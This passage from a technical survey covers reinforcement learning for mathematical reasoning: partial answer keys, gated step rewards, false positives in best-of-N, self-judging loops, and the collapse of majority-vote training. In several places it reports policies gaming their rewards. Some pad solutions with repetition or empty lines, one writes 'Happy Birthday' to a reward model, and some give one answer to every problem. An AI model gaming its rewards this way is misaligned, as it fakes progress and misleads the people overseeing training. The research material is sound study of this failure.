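Adding an answer key for about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the late collapse and gave the best average for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, scoring five points higher than with the full key, but almost all of that gain came from one contest, where the policy solved nine more of 40 problems. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points.

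A policy can also exploit answer checks. In a run with a partial key and doubled step rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such solutions. Giving them no reward did not help much, because the policy produced other kinds of repetition that the team's filter missed.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

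Another remedy is to limit when step scores are used. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used them only for problems where every sampled solution had failed the answer check, a case in which ordinary GRPO provides no training signal. If a problem's sampled solutions included both right and wrong answers, the policy trained on correctness with ordinary GRPO.

Groups of samples with no right answer are common on hard problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy got every sample wrong on 45.6 percent of MATH problems. After one pass of GRPO, it still did so on 39.9 percent.

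When the gate opens, each step receives credit for its own score and those of all later steps, relative to the group average. The next table shows how the gate affects the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, averaging the paper's results on six tests.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, gated | 26.7 |
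| Sum of later step scores, no gate | 21.7 |
| Sum of later step scores, gated (*VeriGate*) | 27.8 |

The gate made both kinds of step reward helpful instead of harmful, and it mattered more than how the scores were combined. The paper's headline improvements, about 20 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12 percent for the 7-billion-parameter policy, are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. For the larger policy, about 71 percent of the sum of the relative gains came from AIME, where the score rose from 6.67 to 10 percent, or one more problem solved out of 30. With the smaller policy, a corrected version of GRPO without step scores reached 26.6 percent, 1.2 points behind the paper's method.

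Agrawal and colleagues prove that their comparison within a group cancels any change that raises or rescales all the credits equally, so the model gains nothing from a style that earns every solution the same bonus. Padding in only some solutions can still be rewarded, because extra positive scores would raise the credit for the steps before them. Their main reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Shihab and colleagues found often gives higher scores when a solution restates its steps.

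They also scored the policies' solutions with *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s reward model, which was not used to train them. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 with the training reward model and 0.03 with *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s. *VeriGate*'s policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. A gap as large as the first policy's is a useful warning of exploitation when no answer key is available. But both policies solved fewer than 2 percent of these problems, so the higher score *VeriGate*'s policy received from *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s reward model did not mean more correct answers.

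### Why more samples can return more wrong answers

Reranking can go wrong without any training. Suppose a system keeps sampling until a solution passes a check. Let α now be the chance that one solution is right and ε the chance that a wrong one passes, and assume that right solutions always pass. The overall pass rate is:

ρ = α + (1 − α)ε

The share of passing solutions that are wrong is (1 − α)ε/ρ. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses these formulas to analyse best-of-N in mathematics.

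If ε is 5 percent and the policy solves a problem half the time, 5 percent of passing solutions are wrong. If the policy solves the problem 1 percent of the time, 83 percent of passing solutions are wrong. The table shows what happens in the second case if the system returns the first solution that passes.

| Maximum attempts | Chance that an attempt is right | Chance of returning a right answer | Chance of returning a wrong answer |
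|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 17% | 83% |

More attempts raise the share of right answers, but only up to α/ρ, or 17 percent. After that, the samples almost certainly include a right answer, but the check can't pick it out. Exceeding 17 percent requires a better check or policy.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined this problem for resampling with imperfect checks, such as unit tests for code. According to the review of the 2024 evidence in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), false positives (wrong answers that pass the check) limit the accuracy of resampling, and weaker models tend to have more of them. The best number of attempts is often small, which makes sense when wrong answers are harmful, because easy problems pass early and later attempts go mostly to problems where a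 pass is likely to be false.

A similar calculation applies to solutions that a loop collects for training. Suppose one solution in N passes on a problem, and ε is 1 percent. If N is 10, about 9 percent of the passing solutions are wrong. If N is 50, about half are wrong, and if N is 100, all of them are. *Mining or Synthesis?* found the same rise in practice, with more false positives among problems that needed more samples. It also found that language model judges underestimated the error rate.

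Extra samples can also hurt when a learned reward model gives answers a score instead of a pass or fail, as happened with *MATH-SHEPHERD*'s 7-billion-parameter reward models. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the average reward from best-of-N may stop growing as N increases when the policy rarely produces good answers.

Majority voting avoids the scorer but is also limited. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that extra samples help a vote only if the policy's most common answer is right. Otherwise, they make a wrong result more likely.

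*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* first measures a checker's error rates, then divides computation between new samples and repeated checks and sets how strict the check should be. Measuring the error rates requires examples with known correct answers.

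## Loops that run without an answer key

Many problems have no answer key, but a loop can still run if the model supplies the feedback itself. Some developers have asked the model to judge its own outputs, while others have rewarded the answers it gives most often or most confidently.

### The model as its own judge

The best-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Weizhe Yuan, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues published in 2024. A single language model answered instructions and scored its own answers. It then trained on pairs of better and worse answers picked using those scores, and the improved model began the next round. This worked for general instructions but poorly for mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) that accuracy in mathematics could even fall from round to round.

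They blamed the scoring of whole solutions. GPT-4o's agreement with human judgements was only 0.32 when it scored mathematical solutions, compared with 0.88 when it picked the better of two candidate steps.

Their own method therefore compares steps. At each point in a solution, the model writes six candidate next steps and judges every pair. The step with the most wins continues the solution, and it forms a training pair with the step that won least often. If all six tie, the method also drops the previous step and tries again from the point before it. Training uses the pairwise loss from rStar-Math. Each step's reward is the log-ratio from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, so the method needs no separate reward model.

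The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. "Seed training" is the fine-tuning that taught the models to write steps and to judge.

| Model and what it judged | Original | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
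| 72B, single steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Judging steps gave a better final result than judging whole solutions at both model sizes, but much of the difference comes from two small contests, AIME and AMC. The 72B model that judged whole solutions lost 2.9 points after the first round because it solved two fewer AIME problems and five fewer AMC problems, while its average on the other four tests rose slightly. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain from judging steps came from solving eight more problems in the same two contests. The 7B model's rise on MATH, from 69.5 to 73.3 percent, is firmer evidence that judging steps helps.

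The three rounds of self-judging used no answer key, but they followed seed training that relied heavily on outside judgement. Zhang and colleagues trained a process reward model on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to find pairs of better and worse steps. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote a judgement of each pair. They kept about 4,700 pairs on which o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict when the two steps were swapped. They also had o1 divide nearly 29,000 existing solutions into steps. For the 7B model, seed training added 15.2 points and the three rounds of self-judging added 4.4.

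The rounds didn't make the model better at judging steps. On 500 held-out pairs, the 7B model chose the better step 57.2 percent of the time before seed training, 92.8 percent after it and 92.2 percent after the third round. The correct choices in this test came from the same reward model and o1, so the figures measure how well the model learned to match its teachers' choices.

Over the rounds, the 72B model's solutions to MATH problems shrank from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half. Policies rewarded for each step had instead padded their solutions with empty lines. A judge that compares candidate steps may prefer the one that gets more done, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judge's preferences contributed to the shift toward fewer, longer steps.

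The model can also judge candidate steps as it answers. Choosing the best of six candidates at every step added 2.3 points to the 72B model's average before the training rounds and 1.8 points after them. The smaller gain after training is consistent with an overlap between training and reranking, but the difference is too small to prove much.

### A reward model trained on its own confident labels

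*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model that is separate from the policy and trains on its own labels. The reward model first trained on 15 percent of the human labels in collections of paired answers to general questions, then scored the remaining pairs. At first it kept a pair only if it gave one answer a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other below 0.45. It trained on its own labels for those pairs and repeated the process. When too few pairs met this rule, it switched to pairs whose probabilities differed by at least 0.3, and it stopped when those ran out too.

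The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

| Data set | 15% of human labels | After self-labelling | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Summarize | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| StackOverflow | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Across three base models, self-labelling added an average of 7.9 points and finished 0.3 points below training on all the human labels. The first pass added the most, about 4.5 points. The second added the least and lowered accuracy in one case, because the reward model was selecting easy pairs it could already handle. Harder pairs in the third pass brought further gains.

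These are large improvements for a reward model that began barely above chance on two of the data sets. The extra accuracy presumably came from knowledge the language model already had, which a few human labels were not enough to bring out. On StackOverflow, using all the human labels was no better than using 15 percent of them, so matching the full set there means little.

However, the experiment doesn't test a closed loop. The reward model labelled fixed collections of answers, and Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it only once, at the end, because of the cost. The reward model therefore never relabelled answers from a policy that had learned to exploit it, which is the situation that caused problems in the over-optimisation experiments.

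### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting can serve as a training reward as well as a way to choose answers. The policy attempts a problem many times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer receives a reward of 1. In the cookie example, three of five attempts gave the wrong answer, 4.5, so training would reward those three and penalise the two correct ones. The method depends on the majority being right more often on other problems.

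In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on MATH and on 919 older AIME problems, using 32 attempts per problem. The policy's accuracy about doubled, roughly matching the best accuracy of a policy trained with the answer key. Both were tested on three contests that neither had trained on.

The result was different on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. The two policies improved at a similar rate at first. The policy trained on votes then peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at about 75 percent of the other policy's final performance, and collapsed. The policy trained with the answer key kept improving slowly. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

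The learned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at the moment of collapse. The policy now wrote almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy is optimal for the reward because if every attempt at every problem ends in "6", every attempt agrees with the majority and gets the maximum reward. The policies that wrote "Happy Birthday" to a process reward model had similarly earned reward without solving the problems.

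### Five rewards that rise and fall

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better settings or a different reward could have prevented the collapse. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and with four rewards based on the policy's confidence in its own output.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
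| Majority voting | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |

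The last three failures follow from how the score is calculated. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so the policy learns to stop early. Averaging removes the penalty for length, but repeated text is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average.

Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat answer-key training on three contests. Later the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem, but nearly every run still degraded. Self-certainty was the most stable of the five, but it brought smaller improvements.

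With majority voting, training collapsed within 180 updates when the model made 32 attempts per problem and within 220 when it made 16, but lasted for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More attempts make the vote more reliable, but He and colleagues argue that they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Even with the most stable settings combined, training still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the problems.

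To see how such training affects a single problem, they trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. This is called *sharpening*, and He and colleagues prove that repeated majority-vote training converges to the initial majority answer if that majority never changes.

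### Timing the collapse to compare models

He and colleagues also use the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary answer-key training. They define the *collapse step* as the first update at which the vote-based reward agrees with the true reward on fewer than 1 percent of attempts. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse was associated with a larger gain on AIME 2024 from answer-key training. The collapse step predicted that gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models with the key.

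The seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195, under settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Because none collapsed between steps 22 and 112, the correlation may mostly separate three weak candidates from four strong ones. The paper also says the indicator needs no answer key, but the indicator is defined by comparing rewards with true answers. The sudden jump in agreement that Shafayat and colleagues saw might be a usable substitute.

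### How wrong votes can push the right way

Sharpening one problem at a time can't explain all the results. He et al. applied TTRL, an earlier method that also trains on majority votes, to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a vote over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 percent. After training, single answers averaged 68.1 percent, so the policy had done more than learn to give its old majority answers every time.

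They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was usually wrong. Its greedy answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right, so something must have carried over between problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. One update adds up the gradients from many problems and applies the sum to parameters that all the problems share. In the batches they measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its gradient points in the same direction as those from other wrong labels.

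To see why, suppose that each of *B* problems contributes a push of length 1 and that the average cosine between two pushes is ρ. The length of their sum is:

√( *B* [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ] )

The total push from 100 wrong labels is 10 if their directions are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 100 if they all push the same way (ρ = 1). Correct labels share a direction weakly. Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between answer-key gradients on problems where the majority was right. With 256 problems, that gives a total of 41, compared with 16 for unrelated directions. In large batches, the shared signal grows almost in proportion to the number of problems, while scattered errors grow only with the square root of that number.

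The errors from wrong votes pointed in scattered directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.0002 and 0.0004 at the start of training, about what a random reward produced. After correcting for sampling noise, the team found that the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the answer-key update, within the margin of error, for all five models they measured. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the policy towards the correct answer on 82 percent of them.

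They then altered the answer-key rewards to compare scattered errors with shared ones. The table shows the estimated cosine with the true answer-key update, where 1 means the same direction. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Share of attempts rewarded wrongly | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key, flipped by solution length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
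| Answer key, flipped by solution length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority voting | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A general-purpose learned reward model | not defined | 0.98 |

The length rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. These errors ruined an update that random errors at the same rate had left intact. A learned reward model's errors are also partly shared across problems, because it tends to favour the same kind of response on each one. The shortfall was small here, but the test used solutions from a policy that had not yet trained against the reward model.

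### Why the agreement doesn't last

Wilson and colleagues measured updates one at a time, but two runs can diverge even when each pair of updates looks alike. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates on votes and, in a separate run, on the answer key. Single-answer accuracy on MATH500 rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. The accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 with votes and 84.5 with the key. The key's main advantage over votes was therefore that it changed which answer the policy gave most often.

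Training on the vote did correct some majorities. The original model's vote got 66 of the hardest-level problems in MATH500 wrong. After 20 updates, the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. None of these problems was used in training.

Over nine updates, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Twenty updates is also far fewer than the hundreds that preceded collapse elsewhere. The two sets of results are compatible if the errors start out scattered and later become shared, since a policy that gives every problem the same answer makes the same error on all of them. Nobody has yet tracked the gradients through that transition.

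In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on votes over longer runs. The accuracy of the vote labels fell steadily before the policy's own accuracy dropped sharply. In another run, they used the answer key to remove every problem with a wrong vote, and training stayed stable. Wrong votes therefore appear to be the main cause of the collapse over a long run, though they may do little damage in a single batch.

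### Small sets of problems

Collapse also depends on how many problems the policy trains on. He and colleagues trained for 600 updates on each of several DAPO subsets, which ranged from 32 to 16,384 problems. The policy stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds and got the same pattern.

This makes *test-time training*, in which the policy trains on the test questions without their answers before answering them, relatively safe. He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy improved on those problems and on AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on AIME 2024, but they describe the gain over a plain vote from the untrained model as limited. TTRL raised its score from 50.8 to 68.1 percent with the same starting model and the same 30 problems, so the size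 of the benefit evidently depends on details of the training.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small training set eventually stops providing a training signal, because the policy learns nothing more from a problem once every attempt at it gives the same answer. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree. The policy therefore continues to be rewarded for making its answers consistent, and giving one answer to every problem is easier than solving them all. With 32 problems, the KL divergence after 600 updates was only 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems.

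He and colleagues also built a set of 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the vote labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. This fits the idea that useful changes carry over through shared parameters. It conflicts somewhat with Wilson and colleagues' prediction that errors build up when training returns to the same problems, though on very small sets training may stop before that happens.

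Training on wrong labels may improve a model because it learns the expected answer format, which it can learn as well from a wrong label as from a right one. He and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the early improvement to this. Wilson and colleagues likewise warn that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Results on other model families are therefore especially important.

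### Why the same reward fails on other models

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. When the models trained on 1,024 problems without an answer key, majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. An ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 updates. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, although it was among the slower rewards to fail in He and colleagues' experiments.

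They also tested wrong labels directly, replacing a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels corrupted. Llama's results were worse once half the labels were wrong, even though its training reward rose almost as fast as with clean labels.

Llama's solutions differed from each other more than Qwen's did, so a lack of variety does not explain the difference between the models. They differed in whether their written reasoning supported the final answer, as assessed by another language model. On mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't justify them. Rahman and colleagues concluded that Llama was memorising answers instead of learning methods that carry over to new problems.

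The team then tried to repair a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on long worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer. Majority-vote training now produced substantial gains. It did not help a version trained on the same text and problems but with only the final solutions, without the reasoning.

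The repaired model could learn without an answer key because people had earlier supplied a large amount of checked material. The mathematical Qwen models probably succeeded for a similar reason, since their developers had added about a trillion mathematics-related tokens to their training. A larger model of the same family isn't necessarily more stable. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, perhaps because the larger model fits wrong labels more readily.

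### Delaying the collapse without many labels

The easiest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, roughly 170 problems with known answers, and used it to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on all their test sets peaked at nearly the same update, so a small labelled set from almost any source would have worked.

They also tried two ways to train for longer. The first was to collect the votes only once, from the original model. The policy remained stable and did about as well as with fresh votes, probably because a policy gains nothing by giving one answer to every problem when the labels are fixed. The second was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, which can be selected without an answer key by choosing the problems with the largest majorities. The policy kept improving over three passes and reached a level comparable to answer-key training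 on the whole set.

Wilson and colleagues report less favourable results for fixed votes. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current model, but they reproduced much less of the update that an answer key would have given. Fixed votes may therefore make learning safer but slower. The slower learning would matter less in a long training run that would otherwise collapse.

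### Buying a few true answers

Wang and colleagues asked how far a limited number of true answers would go. Their budget covered 20 percent of the training problems, chosen as training went along. To decide which ones were worth buying, they compared the advantages that GRPO would assign with the vote label and with the true answer. The value of a true answer is the distance between the two:

value = √ Σ (*A*ᵢ − *Ã*ᵢ)²

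Here *A*ᵢ is attempt *i*'s advantage under the true answer and *Ã*ᵢ its advantage under the vote.

Suppose eight attempts at the cookie problem give 4.5 five times and 6, the right answer, three times. The vote gives each wrong attempt an advantage of 0.77 and each right attempt −1.29. Using the true answer reverses every sign, so the value of the true answer is 5.66, the largest possible for eight attempts. If none of the eight had reached 6, every advantage computed from the true answer would be zero and the value would be 2.83. A true answer is therefore most valuable on problems where the policy often finds the right answer but a wrong answer wins the vote.

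The value of replacing a vote with a bought answer can't be calculated before buying the answer. The method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers on the answers it has already bought. One estimates whether a vote is correct, and the other estimates the value of replacing it. CARE keeps the votes it rates most likely to be correct, buys answers where the estimated value is highest and discards the remaining problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

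| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers of highest actual value, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% true answers chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 71 percent of the gap between votes and full labels for the smallest model, 55 percent for the middle one and 88 percent for the largest. Obtaining answers at random gave almost no improvement. For the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling when it could obtain 40 percent of the answers.

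Choosing the right problems was only part of the solution. The version in the third row used the answer key to find the most valuable problems, which CARE couldn't do, but it still did worse than CARE. It also trained on every remaining vote, including the wrong ones. Random buying worked better too when the team trained only on the bought answers. In these runs, using most of the model's own labels thus gave worse results than leaving them out, although CARE did benefit from the small share of votes it rated most reliable.

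Cheng and colleagues' experiments with step scores support the same conclusion, since an answer key for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent the late collapse. A modest amount of outside correction helped a great deal in both cases, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that where the correction is applied matters as much as the amount.

### When checking is much easier than solving

In some tasks, the model can check its own work with a simple procedure. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 4. Finding an expression that works can take many attempts, but checking one, such as 2 × 3 × 4, takes only arithmetic.

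He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 of these puzzles. After writing an expression, the model followed a checklist to judge whether the expression used every given number exactly once, used no others and equalled the target. The model's own judgement was the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy than with trajectory-level entropy.

At around 200 updates, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit mistakes in the checking. They then recovered, and the policy's true accuracy continued to rise. In the majority-vote runs, accuracy did not recover once the policy found the exploit.

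He and colleagues class this as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic don't change as the policy improves. But in this experiment the outside contribution was a checklist written by people, which the policy had to follow to succeed. No outside program issued the verdicts it trained on. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the checklist's two versions. The instruction-tuned model learned with both, improving from above 60 percent to above 80 percent.

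Countdown is also an unusually favourable case because every rule on the checklist is mechanical. Proof steps rarely come with such a list, although DeepSeekMath-V2 has applied self-verification to proofs too.

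## What theory says a model can gain from its own judgement

When a loop runs without an answer key, the solutions, the labels and the reward model can all come from one model. Any improvement is then puzzling, because the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't gain information just by processing its own outputs.

However, the inequality ignores the computation needed to use information. The number 481 determines its factors, 13 and 37, so finding them adds no information in this technical sense, but it would still help a model that treats 481 as prime. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-improvement similarly makes it easier for a model to use "hidden knowledge" that it already has but that is hard to reach by ordinary sampling.

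### Where a gain can come from

An answer key adds information, but each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the policy solves the problem half the time. If the policy solves it 1 percent of the time, the average verdict carries 0.08 bits. PRIME collected 1,024 verdicts per training cycle, or at most 128 bytes if each is either right or wrong.

A model that trains on its own judgements can still gain from extra computation when it has no answer key. Sampling sixty-four attempts at a problem shows which answer the policy gives most often, which a single attempt can't show. Training on that answer then lets the policy give it on the first attempt.

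The model may also be better at judging answers than at producing them. Finding the factors of 481 takes several trial divisions, but checking that 13 × 37 = 481 takes one multiplication. Researchers have measured how much a model gains from this difference, and the gain varies.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap as the accuracy gained when a judge filters a model's answers. Let *f*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y*. The judge *g* gives the solution a score, and a rule *w* turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The filtered model is:

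*f_w*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) *w*(score of *y*) / *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *J* is the average accuracy over all problems, then:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f_w*) − *J*(*f*)

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. The definition covers reinforcement learning as well as filtering, because setting *w* to e^(score/β) gives the optimum of KL-penalised training.

In the paper's example, someone who earns $12 an hour babysits for 50 minutes. Three of five solutions reach the right answer, $10. The judge accepts two of these and one wrong solution, which adds an invented $2 bonus. Accuracy is 66.7% among the accepted solutions and 60% among all five, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

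For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap on one problem has a simple formula. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *a* the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then:

gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

The gap is positive only if the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. It is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, however good the judge is.

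A model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point. To compare models fairly, Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each problem by the gain a perfect judge could have produced.

### How the gap varies with the model and the task

They measured the gap on base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per problem and one judgement per answer. When the judge reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose with the computation used in pretraining. They suggest it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

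The next table separates the writer from the judge. It gives the gap in percentage points on GSM8K for Qwen-2 models of four sizes.

| Writer | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

Larger judges helped more, and larger writers were harder to help, which matches what *MATH-SHEPHERD* found with reward models. The diagonal shows self-judgement, which added less than three points at every size. Nearly all the judging methods failed on the smallest models, so the paper concludes that these models can't improve themselves. However, the 0.5B model does gain slightly here.

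On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41 percent correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the right answer either, so it gains little from judging its own answers.

On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72B Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The 7B model solved 2.1 percent and gained nothing. A model can therefore be unable to check answers to a task even when they are easy to check in principle.

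### Why the gap closes over repeated rounds

When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It closed no more slowly in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Pass@*k* rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, so the models were losing some of their rarer correct answers. Part of the first-round improvement in the 7B and 14B models came from learning the required answer format.

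The formula helps to explain why the gap closes. Each pass through the filter multiplies the odds of a right solution by *a*/*b*. Accuracy would approach 100 percent if those rates stayed fixed, but *b* rises because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 solutions, the reward model gave high scores to all the right ones and to 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so *a* is 1 and *b* is initially 0.25. Once training has removed the low-scoring solutions, the only wrong ones left are those the reward model scores highly, so *b* is 1 and the gap is zero.

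These measurements used answers from models that had not been trained to score well with the judge. Reinforcement learning does train the model this way, so it favours whatever the judge overrates. If *b* rises above *a*, the gap becomes negative and further filtering lowers accuracy. The figures also come from base models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models that reason at length may start with a larger gap, but reinforcement learning could still close it.

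### Sharpening and the need for coverage

Huang and colleagues study the simplest form of self-judgement, in which a solution's score is its log-probability under the starting model. They call a model *sharpened* if, on all but a share ε of problems, it gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to *y*\*, the starting model's most probable complete solution.

A model can easily compute the probability of a given solution, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard because the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length. The model therefore has an advantage as a judge, even though its judgements reflect only the probabilities it already assigns.

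A sampling method can't reinforce *y*\* until it appears, and a solution with probability *p* appears about once in 1/*p* samples. The paper's *coverage coefficient* averages this number over problems:

*C* = E[1 / π_base(*y*\*)]

If *y*\* has a probability of 0.5 on one problem, 0.1 on another and 0.001 on a third, the three terms are 2, 10 and 1,000, and *C* is about 337. The hardest problem accounts for almost all of it.

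Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples solutions and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to *C*/ε². Halving ε, the share of failed problems, therefore takes about four times as many samples. *C* grows as the solution being sought becomes less probable, so a solution with a probability of one in a million stays practically out of reach. A simple method that draws many solutions to each problem and fine-tunes the model on the most probable one comes close to this limit.

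The limit has exceptions. Varying the number of samples from problem to problem reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε. Reinforcement learning with an exploration bonus can avoid the dependence on *C* when trying some solutions also gives the model information about others. In unfavourable cases the bonus doesn't remove that dependence, and ordinary PPO and GRPO don't include such a bonus.

Sharpening can stop once *y*\* has a probability above one half. Greedy decoding is then certain to find it, because each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half given the tokens before it.

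None of this guarantees that *y*\* is correct. In the paper's experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 solutions often beat greedy decoding, across seven models and six tasks. But in the original self-consistency experiments, weighting votes by a similar probability did not improve on a simple majority vote. Sharpening and voting can also favour different answers. Suppose one answer comes from a single solution with a probability of 0.05, while another comes from 30 solutions with probabilities of 0.02 each. Sharpening picks the first answer, but voting picks the second, which has a total probability of 0.6.

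The theorem also assumes that the starting model remains the judge and that the trained model can represent the filtered distribution. Retraining the reward model every round changes the target, so the guarantee applies to one round at most.

### How majority-vote training turns a small lead into certainty

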